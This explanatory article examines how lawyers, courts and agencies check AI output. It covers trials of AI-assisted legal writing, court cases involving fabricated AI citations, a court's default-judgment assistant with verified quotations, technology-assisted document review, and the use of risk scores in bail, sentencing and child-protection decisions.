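The researchers preregistered a prediction that the early group would write better summaries but do worse once they lost the AI, because they would have engaged less with the material. The early group's summaries were 50% to 70% better, according to the University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*, and they finished sooner. Contrary to the prediction, early use of AI did not reduce comprehension, and the early group also wrote better memos on the new facts, when nobody had AI.

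When the researchers accounted for the quality of each student's summary, the early group's advantage disappeared. Schwarcz concludes that Gemini helped students understand the rule and that this understanding carried over. But students had their own summaries beside them when they applied the rule, so the early group may have done better partly because they had better notes. The multiple-choice questions are a cleaner test of understanding because students answered them without notes, and the reported finding there is only that early use did no harm.

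This distinction hardly matters for most office work, since a lawyer writing a memo can keep good notes open. It matters more in court, when a judge asks something the notes don't cover.

In the last task, however, when everyone revised their memos with Gemini, the weaker memos improved but many of the stronger ones got slightly worse. Schwarcz suspects that students who were tired and had only 20 minutes deferred too much to the AI. He says that AI edits can subtly blur a writer's meaning, and the writer may not notice because the intended meaning is still clear to them. He calls this explanation speculation.

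The evidence on revision is also weaker than the evidence on early use. Both groups revised with Gemini, so there was no comparison group that spent the 20 minutes revising unaided. Some of the pattern may be regression to the mean. A memo that scored very highly the first time probably owed part of its score to luck, such as a generous grader, and would tend to score lower on a second reading even if unchanged. For the same reason, the weakest memos would tend to score higher.

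Earlier trials had not settled whether AI harms strong performers. Schwarcz recalls that GPT-4 helped weaker students and hurt some stronger ones, while o1-preview and Vincent AI helped both groups. He thinks the later result may apply only to quickly revising something the writer has already thought through.

### Where in the task to bring AI in

These results favour using AI early, when the lawyer still has time to check its work, and on a part of the task small enough to check. In Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, Schwarcz similarly recommends limiting AI to narrow, well-defined parts of a project and to work whose reasoning the lawyer can assess and explain. He also recommends that lawyers use it less when they are tired or facing tight deadlines.

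For the memo on the departing employee, the lawyer might have AI combine the state's statute and leading cases into a rule. The lawyer would then check the rule against those sources and apply it to the employee's contract without AI. The trial did not test AI at the stage of applying the rule, so it doesn't show that AI would do harm there, and in the earlier trial o1-preview deepened the analysis in half of the assignments. But a lawyer who has applied the rule alone has their own view to compare with any AI draft.

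Quebec's checklist for judges puts the judge's own analysis first, which seems to conflict with having AI draft first. The two are compatible if AI helps only to state the general rule, because a statement of the rule anchors a reader much less than a draft that already says who should win. A judge also has to be impartial between the parties, while a lawyer's memo serves one client.

At the end of the task, the lawyer could ask AI to list possible problems instead of rewriting the text. The lawyer would then decide on each one separately, so no sentence would change unnoticed. None of these trials tested that approach, but it avoids the damage that Schwarcz describes. A lawyer with a strong draft and 20 minutes left should probably check the draft again rather than reword it.

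None of this shows what happens to lawyers who use AI every day for years. A three-hour experiment can measure whether students understood one rule, but not whether they are still learning to work out unfamiliar rules by themselves. Schwarcz thinks the larger risk is that they stop learning this, and says nobody has data on it. He bans AI for his first-year students and would introduce it in the second and third years, once students can spot ambiguous language and raise counterarguments without help. He acknowledges that this is a cautious guess, and his own trial neither supports nor contradicts it.

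### How far the trials apply to a law firm

All the participants in these trials were students. Schwarcz thinks his students are a fair stand-in for first- or second-year lawyers, and predicts that senior lawyers would gain more because they have spent years judging other people's drafts. The opposite is also possible, since an experienced specialist has less to gain from a competent summary. Schwarcz estimates that a proper test would need about 100 lawyers for three hours each, which he has not been able to afford.

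The British law firm Ashurst tested AI with its lawyers from November to March and reported that it halved drafting time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Gen AI Cut Lawyers’ Drafting Time in Half, UK’s Ashurst Says*. Unlike the academic trials, this test used practising lawyers, but the firm was assessing its own tools and staff.

The tasks were also short and self-contained. In the 2026 trial, students received the five sources they needed, so they could not miss an important case or rely on one from the wrong state. Real research is open-ended, and checking every authority in a draft will not reveal one that the AI failed to find. The only protection is a separate search on the main point, which takes extra time that these trials did not measure.

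Better models have since replaced all the ones in these trials. Current models would probably write better drafts and invent less, but a firm still wouldn't know how well its lawyers would catch the remaining errors. The trials also never scored the AI's drafts without a lawyer's check, so they don't measure how much the check added.

### When the check fails

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes decisions in which the court found or implied that a party relied on content made up by AI, with a few exceptions where AI use was only alleged. Most entries involve citations to nonexistent cases. The database had 2,334 entries by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

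The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. But the latest figures are likely to rise, because he often finds decisions late. The database grew by 150 entries between 10 October and the November report, but only 117 entries date from the fourth quarter, so some of the additions were probably older decisions.

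Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database in October. Of the 1,492 entries from the United States, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from four in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Only 117 of the 587 name the AI tool. About half of those name ChatGPT or another GPT model, but 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers, so a firm can't rely on banning public chatbots. In one of these cases, the lawyer had used Westlaw's CoCounsel, and the court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal providers.

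Some lawyers may not realise they are using AI. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior English prosecutor cited a nonexistent case to the High Court. The case reportedly came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". A rule requiring checks only on AI drafts would not have covered this citation, so firms should check every authority, wherever it came from.

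The errors are also becoming harder to find. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, observed that they are now often false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that a real case cited for something it didn't decide will pass an automated citation check. A quick skim may only confirm that the case concerns a related area of law, so the lawyer has to read the relevant part of the decision. As models stop inventing cases, checking that a case exists will catch fewer errors, and the ones left will be those that take longest to find.

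Asking an AI again is a poor substitute for reading the source. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made fake AI citations famous, two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court asked for copies, they submitted texts that ChatGPT had also written. Midwest Frontier AI reports that Google's AI summaries still sometimes describe a nonexistent case from its citation alone, even when the ordinary search results below include a court order identifying it as fake.

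Those court orders create another problem, because they put the names of invented cases into legitimate legal databases. A lawyer who searches for one of those names may get a result and stop checking. The legal database Lexis is adding a notice to decisions that mention unverifiable citations, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), but the notice will help only a lawyer who opens the decision.

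A lawyer also can't count on the other side to find the error. In a 2025 California appeal, the court fined a lawyer $10,000 for filing briefs with fabricated citations. It also refused to award fees to the opposing lawyers, who had not reported the fabrications and apparently learned of them only from the court, according to the ABA Journal.

### A judge's order with invented parties

Judges' own staff can make the same mistakes. In July 2025, US District Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law that restricts diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. His order named as plaintiffs 11 people and organisations who were never parties to the case. It also attributed four phrases to the law that it does not contain, and cited declarations from four people who, in the Fifth Circuit's words, "do not appear in the record at all and may not even exist".

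Wingate later explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, on an early draft, and that the draft reached the court's public record without his chambers' usual review. He called this "a lapse in human oversight". On 22 October 2026, the Fifth Circuit cancelled the longer-lasting injunction he later issued and sent the case to a different judge (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*). The appeals court imposed no sanction and did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

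Most of the errors in the first order concerned the case file and the text of the statute, not precedents. A reviewer could have found the problem within minutes by comparing the draft with the list of parties, but would have missed most of it by looking up only the citations. The third step of the procedure therefore covers facts as well as authorities.

The court's attempt to correct the order also failed. Two days after the order appeared, the state's lawyers reported errors. The court removed the original from the public record and replaced it with a version that had the same date and still cited a nonexistent decision, which suggests that nobody checked the whole document again. In an Oregon case that Vaquill AI describes, lawyers deleted invented cases from a brief but kept the statements of law that those cases had been cited to support. The judge held that this did not correct the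 brief. When an authority turns out to be invented, the lawyer has to research the point again or drop it.

Lawyers also have to be open about such an error. In June 2026, the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court wrote that they might have received a lighter penalty if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they first tried to correct the filing. It told lawyers who find such an error to alert the court and the other side immediately and disclose where it came from.

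### What the recorded failures cannot show

These cases show how checks fail, but they are not enough to show how often, because many errors leave no public trace. A lawyer may delete an invented case before filing, or file a false quotation that nobody notices. Charlotin concludes that there are not many cases, "all things considered".

Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* estimates a rate of about one failure per 41,000 cases, based on roughly 955 documented failures and about 40 million US court cases filed since January 2023. Clio, which sells software to law firms, acknowledges that the true number of failures is almost certainly higher because the count includes only those that somebody caught. The 40 million also include cases in which nobody used AI, so the rate among filings that AI helped to write must be higher, but nobody knows by how much.

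The trial of Vincent AI and o1-preview avoids this problem because the researchers examined all the finished work. Its rate for o1-preview, about one invention in 23 assignments, is far higher than Clio's figure. But the participants were students with no client or judge to answer to, and the model dates from 2024, so the rate is a poor estimate for a careful firm today.

A firm can estimate how often its filings cite invented authority by rechecking a random sample of past filings. If it thoroughly rechecks 300 and finds no invented authority, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its filings contain any.

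## When AI examines the file and a reviewer rules on each point

A lawyer who checks an AI's memo has to work out what each sentence depends on before verifying it. The check is simpler if the AI answers a fixed list of narrow questions about a file and cites the page behind each answer. The reviewer opens the page, then accepts or changes the answer. Stanford researchers built such a tool with the Los Angeles court for default judgments in debt cases. Their trial is unusually informative because it also tested the AI alone.

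### Four minutes a file

Reviewing 30,000 requests a year at four minutes each takes 2,000 hours, roughly one full-time job. A thorough review takes much longer. Daniel Bernal of the research team said in Stanford Law School's *Justice for All* that checking the documents the statute requires from debt buyers took more than 30 minutes per case, which would add up to more than 15,000 hours a year for the court. Law students who followed the team's written guidelines took about 14 minutes per case, or about 7,000 hours a year at the court's volume.

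The court's check matters because defendants respond in only 6% of its debt collection cases, so usually nobody else makes one. California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2014) explained that defendants often don't know how to respond, particularly if they are unaware that the original lender sold their debt.

Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. They concluded that it should have refused 4% of them, for example because the creditor had sued too late or essential evidence was missing. It should have reduced the sum in 10%, and required the creditor to amend the papers first in 32%. The 4% is only seven or eight cases, so the true rate could be about 2% to 8%. If the sample is typical of all 30,000 requests, the court grants between 600 and 2,400 judgments a year that it should refuse outright.

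### How the assistant reaches a recommendation

The researchers split each of the seven requirements into smaller points, such as whether the complaint gives a date of last payment and whether a sworn declaration supports that date. The tool, called the Default Assistant, then works through the file in five steps, without recommending whether to grant the judgment.

1. Software converts the scanned file into text and stores it page by page.
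2. For each point, a search retrieves the four or ten pages most likely to matter.
3. The LLM copies out the quotations and tables on those pages that bear on the point.
4. A program looks for each quotation in the original file. It discards any it cannot find and replaces the others with the file's exact words.
5. Only then does the LLM write a recommendation, "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with a short explanation that cites the remaining quotations.

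The reviewer sees the quotations under the recommendation and can open the page each one came from, where the quoted words are usually highlighted. A requirement fails if any one of its points fails.

Because the program looks up each quotation before the LLM writes its answer, an invented quotation should not reach the reviewer as a cited source. But a real quotation can still mislead the reviewer if the search misses another relevant page. Suppose the complaint gives one payment date and a statement on page 40 gives another. If the search doesn't retrieve page 40, the assistant will quote the complaint accurately, and a reviewer who opens only the cited page will see nothing wrong. The researchers rarely saw the search miss relevant pages in the 20 files they used to develop the tool, but 20 is a small sample for a court whose files vary so much in format.

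Worledge and colleagues chose citations because earlier studies had found that explanations of an AI's reasoning can lead people to accept more of its wrong answers. Evidence that people can check seems to reduce that problem. The Worledge trial did not compare the assistant with a version without citations, so it can't show how much the citations contributed.

### What the trial found

The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review files with or without the assistant. All the students first received 80 minutes of training, which one of the court's research attorneys had helped design. The researchers assigned each student 12 files, with a limit of ten minutes per file, and compared 204 evaluations from each group.

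Students with the assistant marked 93.6% of requirements correctly, compared with 88.3% for students without it. They also took 25.9% less time per requirement, which works out to a little over four minutes instead of nearly six for a file with seven requirements.

| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim is in time | 78% | 87% | 88% | 34% |
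| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 31% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 18% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 30% |
| Request for judgment matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 24% |

The gain in accuracy over students working alone was statistically significant only for the payment date, the balance and the address. The time savings were significant for every requirement except the chain of ownership and the debtor's agreement.

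Across all seven requirements, students with AI scored about one percentage point higher than the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance. On the last requirement in the table, which involves comparing two documents to see whether the creditor now wants more than it first claimed, the students' changes to the AI's marks made the results worse on balance.

Students corrected most of the AI's wrong marks, but students working alone on the same files got slightly more of those points right. The AI's wrong advice therefore misled some students who would otherwise have answered correctly. This happened in only a few cases per requirement, and the AI's correct advice prevented more errors than its wrong advice caused.

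If students corrected 60% of the AI's wrong marks, the overall figures imply that they also changed nearly 4% of its right ones. By the formula for team accuracy, reviewers with those rates would stop improving on an AI once it was right about 94% of the time. GPT-4.1 was already right about 93% of the time, so the human check may stop being useful once AI is only slightly more accurate.

### Which errors the assistant prevented

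The published rates are precise enough to work out how many defects the students missed and how many false alarms they raised. A missed defect is a requirement that a student wrongly marked as satisfied, and a false alarm is one that a student wrongly marked as not satisfied.

| Requirement | Defects | Missed, alone | Missed, with AI | False alarms, alone | False alarms, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
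| Date of last payment | 32 | 3 | 1 | 42 | 23 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 6 | 7 | 25 | 9 |
| Request matches complaint | 18 | 7 | 1 | 13 | 18 |
| Balance | 14 | 3 | 2 | 26 | 9 |
| Chain of ownership | 6 | 3 | 3 | 22 | 11 |
| Agreement to the debt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Sworn declaration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 89 | 22 | 14 | 145 | 77 |

Students with the assistant made 76 fewer errors, mostly because they rejected sound papers less often. They raised 68 fewer false alarms and missed eight fewer defects. Six of those eight defects involved comparing the request with the complaint.

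That would save creditors and the court some trouble, but the problem the audit found is that the court almost never rejects a request. In one sample of 92, it rejected none on these grounds, although six had defects serious enough to bar a judgment. Worledge and colleagues point out that their students were much more willing to reject requests, which may have left the assistant less room to help them find defects. The court's staff might therefore gain more from the assistant than the students did, but they might also dismiss its warnings because they are used to approving nearly everything.

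The most serious defects were too rare for the trial to settle this. Only 11 of the 204 evaluations in each group involved a file that the court should have refused outright. Students alone rejected the file in eight of these evaluations, and students with AI did so in nine. Small changes in the sample can also reverse some of these results. In the first report of the trial, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), students with AI found one fewer defective balance than students without it. After the researchers removed 12 files from the test set, students with AI had found one more.

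Some of the recorded errors may not be errors. The students who set the reference answers agreed on the payment date only 88% of the time, before the researchers took the majority view.

The conditions also differed from the court's. The participants were new to this work and used the assistant for one session, so the trial can't show whether people check less carefully after months of mostly correct marks. They had more time than court staff. They also had a checklist of requirements, which is not standard at the court and may itself have improved their accuracy. Court staff who already use their full four minutes might not finish sooner with the assistant, but they might check more. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court, which should be a much better test.

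The AI assistant has already been tested for one kind of bias. Defendants' names in 155 files were replaced with names that people associate with different races and genders, and the assistant's average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups. The test didn't include reviewers, so it doesn't show whether they would treat the assistant's marks the same way for every defendant.

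### Choosing steps that are quicker to check than to do

The time savings suggest giving the AI the steps in which checking an answer takes less time than finding it. Students saved about 30% or more of their time on the payment date, the balance, the address and the sworn declaration. Each of these requires an unaided reviewer to search many pages for a particular fact, which is quick to confirm once someone points to the page. Worledge and colleagues suggest looking for other tasks of this kind, such as eviction cases, where staff search leases and rent ledgers to verify what a tenant owes.

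The smaller savings fit the same rule. Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt is usually in one place, so the AI saves the reviewer little searching. Having the right pages makes it easier to check the chain of ownership, but the reviewer still has to follow the debt through each sale and decide whether the papers prove all of them. An AI could instead list the sales with their pages and leave the conclusion to the reviewer, although the trial did not test that.

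Other research supports this. In *JudgmentLens*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 16 people without legal training read Chinese court judgments. Participants finished faster with an AI tool that linked its explanations to passages in the judgment than with an ordinary PDF, but their comprehension scores did not reliably differ. In *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI*, Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues (2025) distinguish simple labels, such as the organisations a document names, from complex ones, such as which precedents control a case. They warn that errors in complex labels are consequential and hard to detect, and they found that general-purpose AI performed poorly on those labels. Current models probably do better, but that doesn't make their remaining errors easier for a reviewer to see.

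How long a check takes also depends on the AI's answer. If the assistant marks the address as satisfied and cites page 12, the reviewer can confirm this in seconds. If it finds no evidence of the address, it has no page to cite, and the reviewer may have to search the whole file. A court that allows the same few seconds for every mark will get a weak check on the marks that count against the creditor. The court would do better to allow several minutes for each of these, using the time saved on the others.

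### When nobody can read every document

In Los Angeles, a person still rules on every file. Litigation often involves too many documents for a person to review each one, and lawyers have relied on machine ranking for well over a decade. A US federal court first approved technology-assisted review in 2012, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. Courts in Ireland, England and Australia had also approved it by the end of 2016.

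In the version called continuous active learning, lawyers read and label the top-ranked documents, and the program uses those labels to rank the rest again. The lawyers stop when new batches contain few relevant documents. Nobody reads the remaining documents, so the ranking replaces a reviewer's judgment on them.

The lawyers estimate what they missed by reading a random sample of the discarded pile, a check called an elusion test. ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation* reports that this test is becoming the industry's preferred way to validate a review. ACEDS is an association of specialists in this work, and TAR stands for technology-assisted review.

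Suppose a company has a million documents. Its lawyers read the 100,000 that the program ranks highest and find 18,000 relevant ones. They then read a random sample of 2,400 from the 900,000 unread documents and find eight relevant ones.

- The share of relevant documents in the sample is 8 ÷ 2,400, or about 0.33%.
- Applied to the whole discarded pile, that share gives about 3,000 missed documents.
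- Estimated recall is 18,000 ÷ (18,000 + 3,000), or about 86%.

The estimate is less certain than it looks because it depends on only eight documents. The number missed could plausibly be from about 1,300 to 5,900, so recall could be between 75% and 93%. Vendors often describe a sample of this size as having a margin of error of ±2% at 95% confidence. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) objects that this phrase means only that 2,400 documents were sampled at random. In the example, a client who thought it meant that recall was accurate to within two points would be badly misled.

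Larger samples help but soon become expensive. Lawyers can instead sample the whole collection and count how many of the relevant documents in the sample the review found. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), the sample needs about 385 relevant documents to measure recall to within about five percentage points. If only 1% of the collection is relevant, lawyers would have to read about 38,500 documents to find that many.

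The elusion test also assumes that the lawyers correctly labelled everything they read. ACEDS warns that sampling only the discarded pile can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers marked as relevant or irrelevant. In the example, the lawyers marked 82,000 of the documents they read as irrelevant. If a second reading of a sample showed that 3% of these were relevant, the lawyers would have missed about 2,460 more relevant documents. Recall would fall from 86% to about 77%, and human error would account for nearly half the missed documents.

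*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* argues that the whole effort needs this kind of test, because recall measures the whole effort, whatever mix of people and software did the work. Vendors and commentators sometimes suggest testing only the ranking program. If the company had first used a keyword search to reduce three million documents to one million, the lawyers would also have to sample the other two million, because any relevant documents among them would count as missed.

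### Racial covenants in Santa Clara County

A public office can use the same division, with AI searching the records and people ruling on what it finds. Many old American property deeds contain racial covenants, clauses that barred people of certain races from buying or living in a home. The US Supreme Court made them unenforceable in 1948, but they are still in the records. In 2021, California required every county to find and redact them. Santa Clara County has 84 million pages of records. Two of its staff read 89,000 pages by hand and found about 400 covenants.

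The county then worked with Surani, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), who describe the project in *AI for Scaling Legal Reform*. They trained a small open LLM on pages that people had labelled and ran it on 5.2 million pages of older records. The model flags a suspected covenant and highlights the clause on an image of the page. County staff review the result, and the statute requires the county's lawyers to approve each redaction. The run took six days and cost $258. One person reading nonstop at one minute per page would have needed almost ten years.

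Few pages contain a covenant, so the county needed a model with very few false alarms. If the model had wrongly flagged 1% of pages, the lawyers would have had about 52,000 unnecessary pages to read, compared with the roughly 7,500 deeds with covenants that it found. Keyword searches raised too many false alarms because words such as "White" are often surnames or parts of street names.

On 739 test pages, the trained model found 99.4% of the covenants and raised no false alarms. But when the researchers ran it on the full collection, it wrongly flagged several deeds from the 1970s that contained clauses banning racial discrimination. The test pages from Santa Clara all dated from before the 1940s, so the test could not have revealed this problem. The researchers then excluded results below a confidence threshold and checked a random 200 of the rest. Two were wrong, which puts precision at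 about 99%.

The evidence on recall is weaker. A sample of flagged pages can't show what the model missed, and the 99.4% recall figure comes from the test pages. About 70% of those contained a covenant, compared with fewer than two in 1,000 in the full collection. The researchers had also found many of their labelled pages by searching for racial terms, so the test may have underrepresented covenants with unusual wording or with a key word that the scanner garbled.

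An elusion test could check this, but it would need a large sample. If the model missed one covenant in ten, only about one unflagged page in 6,200 would contain a covenant, and a sample of 2,400 would probably contain none. The county would have to read about 18,700 pages to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. At a minute per page, that would take about 310 hours, a tiny fraction of the time needed for a full manual search.

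Whether those hours are worth spending depends on how much harm a missed page causes. A covenant that stays in the records is offensive, but nobody can enforce it, and California law protects the county from liability for failing to find one. A court that misses a defect in a debt buyer's papers may let the creditor take part of someone's wages, so the court has much more reason to spend the hours on the sample.

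## When AI gives a risk score and an official decides

A clerk who doubts an AI's mark on a debt file can open the cited page, but a judge can't check a risk score this way because it predicts something that hasn't happened yet. The judge can confirm that the defendant's record is correct, but not that the defendant will come back to court. The official mainly chooses how much weight to give the score, and gets feedback on that choice months later, if at all.

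### How a pretrial score works

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is one of the best-known American pretrial scores. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes how judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, use it at a defendant's first hearing after arrest.

1. The PSA takes nine facts about the defendant's age and criminal history. It does not use race or gender.
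2. Each fact adds points according to its weight. The weights appear to come from a statistical model, rounded to whole numbers so that staff can add them up easily.
3. The totals become three scores. Two have six levels and cover the risk of missing court and of committing a new crime. The third is a yes-or-no flag for new violent crime.
4. A second formula combines the scores with local policy, including how much risk the county will tolerate, and recommends either cash bail or a signature bond.

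A defendant on a signature bond goes free on a promise to return, while one given cash bail must first deposit money. Suppose a score adds one point for a pending charge and two for a recent missed court date. A defendant with both has three points, which might put them in the third of six categories. The judge sees the three scores and the recommendation before deciding.

Unlike the scores, the recommendation includes a policy choice about how much risk to accept. Two counties could give the same defendant the same scores and make different recommendations because one tolerates more missed court dates than the other.

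Researchers usually measure a score's accuracy by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it ranks a random person who later misses court above a random person who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, that found values from 0.64 to 0.73. Larger studies of sentencing tools found 0.57 to 0.75. A typical pretrial score therefore ranks about three in ten such pairs in the wrong order. A score with a good AUC can still be badly calibrated, for example by estimating everyone's risk at twice its true level, and very few validation studies check for this.

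### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Dane County hosted the first randomised field trial of a risk score in court. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The judge saw the score, called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), in a randomly chosen half of the cases, and the researchers calculated its recommendation for every case.

| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
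|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| PSA recommended cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| PSA recommended a signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge's decisions matched the PSA in 70% of cases even when the judge hadn't seen it, and seeing it raised agreement by less than six percentage points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's statement that judges followed the PSA 70% of the time therefore makes it sound more influential than it was. Seeing the PSA also made no significant difference to the judge's error rate for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

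The records don't show who would have returned without cash bail, so the researchers had to deal with this selective labels problem to count errors.

Random assignment avoids this problem. Suppose defendants are randomly split into two groups of 1,000, and the judge sees the score for only one group. Without the score, the judge gives 750 defendants signature bonds and 600 of them return. With the score, the judge gives 740 signature bonds and 610 return. Each group should contain about the same number of people, *N*, who would return on a signature bond. The judge set needless bail for *N* − 600 people without the score and *N* − 610 with it, so the score prevented ten needless bail orders whatever *N* is. Missed court dates also fell from 150 to 130, so the judge made 30 fewer errors in total. This method measures the change in errors but not the total number of errors. It requires that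 defendants don't know whether the judge saw the score, since knowing could itself change their behaviour.

The trial had no group in which the PSA's recommendation alone determined bail. If the judge set cash bail and the PSA would have recommended a signature bond, nobody knows how the defendant would have behaved on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the best and worst results the PSA could have had. Even in the best case, following the PSA alone would have led to needless cash bail more often than the judge's decisions did. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge set it in about 25%.

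Whether the judge clearly did better than the PSA depends on how bad needless bail is compared with wrongful release. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly better if one needless bail order is at least 1.63 times as bad as one wrongful release. For new violent crime, the judge was clearly better even if needless bail is only about a third as bad. The PSA was not clearly better at any weighting the researchers tried. They also gave the same facts to Llama 3, an open LLM. It too was harsher than the judge, but it is now several generations old.

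The analysis counts bail as correct for anyone who would have misbehaved on a signature bond, even if bail would not have stopped them. The interim data cover only about 40% of the cases in the trial. Grimon and Mills point out in *Better Together?* (2025) that the trial evaluated only one judge. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found some signs that the PSA made this judge more lenient with women and stricter with high-risk men. The later analysis found no significant improvement in accuracy for either sex.

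### When judges depart from the score

In 2003, Virginia gave its judges a risk score for sentencing, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response, but found no detectable drop in incarceration or improvement in public safety. In a working-paper version, they report that judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, and that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

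Judges departed from the recommendations systematically. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, age, marital status and employment predicted more lenient departures, while Black defendants got longer sentences than the recommendations implied. The racial pattern is much harder to defend than the others, some of which probably reflect aims other than preventing crime. For example, young people reoffend more often, so youth raises a risk score, but many judges see it as a reason for mercy.

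In a simulation where judges strictly followed the recommendations, sentences would have been shorter and incarceration lower, but reoffending slightly higher. The legislature wanted roughly this tradeoff. The simulation assumes that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score, so it doesn't account for anything else the judges knew about them.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied overrides by each of 62 bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where the law required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial. They compared the misconduct rate among the people each judge released with the rate the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Holding the share equal meant that any gap reflected the judge's skill at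 spotting risk, rather than a wish to release more people. The researchers used differences between strict and lenient judges to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, as Kleinberg and colleagues had in New York.

When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it did, and the other 10%, about six judges, did better. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of judges chose their overrides no better than chance.

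Both groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so no one could have told from the number of overrides which judges were good at them. The two groups also had similar politics and years of experience, although the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The groups differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked.

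| | Judges whose overrides helped | Judges whose overrides did harm |
|---|---|---|
| Facts outside the score | Gave weight to aggravating factors, which predict misconduct well | Gave weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little |
| Conditions of release | More often ordered treatment or counselling | More often set money bail |
| After hearing that another defendant had committed a violent crime on release | Reacted less | Jailed more low-risk defendants |
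| Factors they called important in a survey | Mental health, substance abuse, financial resources | Demographic factors such as race |

The researchers also trained a model to imitate the judges' decisions from the recorded facts alone. The better judges outperformed the model's imitation of them, so the extra information they used must have helped. The other judges did worse than the model's imitation of them, so for them the extra information mostly added noise. This is good evidence that useful overrides depend on relevant facts that the score omits. The details in the table are less certain because they describe only about six successful judges.

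The Wisconsin result, in which the judge did better than the score, is compatible with Angelova and colleagues' result because the two studies made different comparisons. The Wisconsin analysis compared the judge with a recommendation that favoured cash bail much more often than the judge did. Angelova and colleagues let the algorithm release as many people as each judge, so they tested only which of the two ranked defendants better. A score can rank people well and still come with recommendations that are too strict. If a county's judges constantly override the recommendations in the same direction, the county should check the cut-off before blaming the judges.

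A court system could not simply require its weaker judges to follow the risk score where the law reserves bail decisions for a judge. In Europe, the *SCHUFA* ruling also suggests that a score officials always follow may itself count as the decision.

### A score that helped without being followed

The most encouraging trial comes from child protection. Agencies in the United States receive about four million calls a year alleging abuse or neglect and can't visit every family. Staff have minutes to decide whom to investigate. Grimon and Mills ran the trial in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers make this decision together.

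The county's algorithm gives each child a score from 1 to 20, which reflects the chance that the authorities will place the child in foster care within two years. Its AUC is 0.76. The algorithm relies mainly on the family's past contact with the agency, which workers could already look up, and does not use the new allegation. The teams heard the allegation first, then looked at the score and discussed the case until they agreed.

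Over 17 months, the researchers randomly assigned whether a score was available for the households of 4,681 children. Teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available. The researchers measured harm to the children using statewide hospital records, so the measure didn't depend on the agency's own decisions.

Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, from about 0.17 to 0.13 per child. If the score had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit fell by 0.05 standard deviations. Likewise, if the score had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance just under 5% of the time. The researchers had registered the six outcomes in advance, but not the index. The result is promising, but another trial could easily find a smaller effect or none.

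The teams chose better among children at every risk level. They didn't investigate more families or shift their attention to children with high scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had a score, compared with 6% when it didn't. The children the teams decided not to investigate also later had fewer of these hospital visits, though that difference was only marginally significant.

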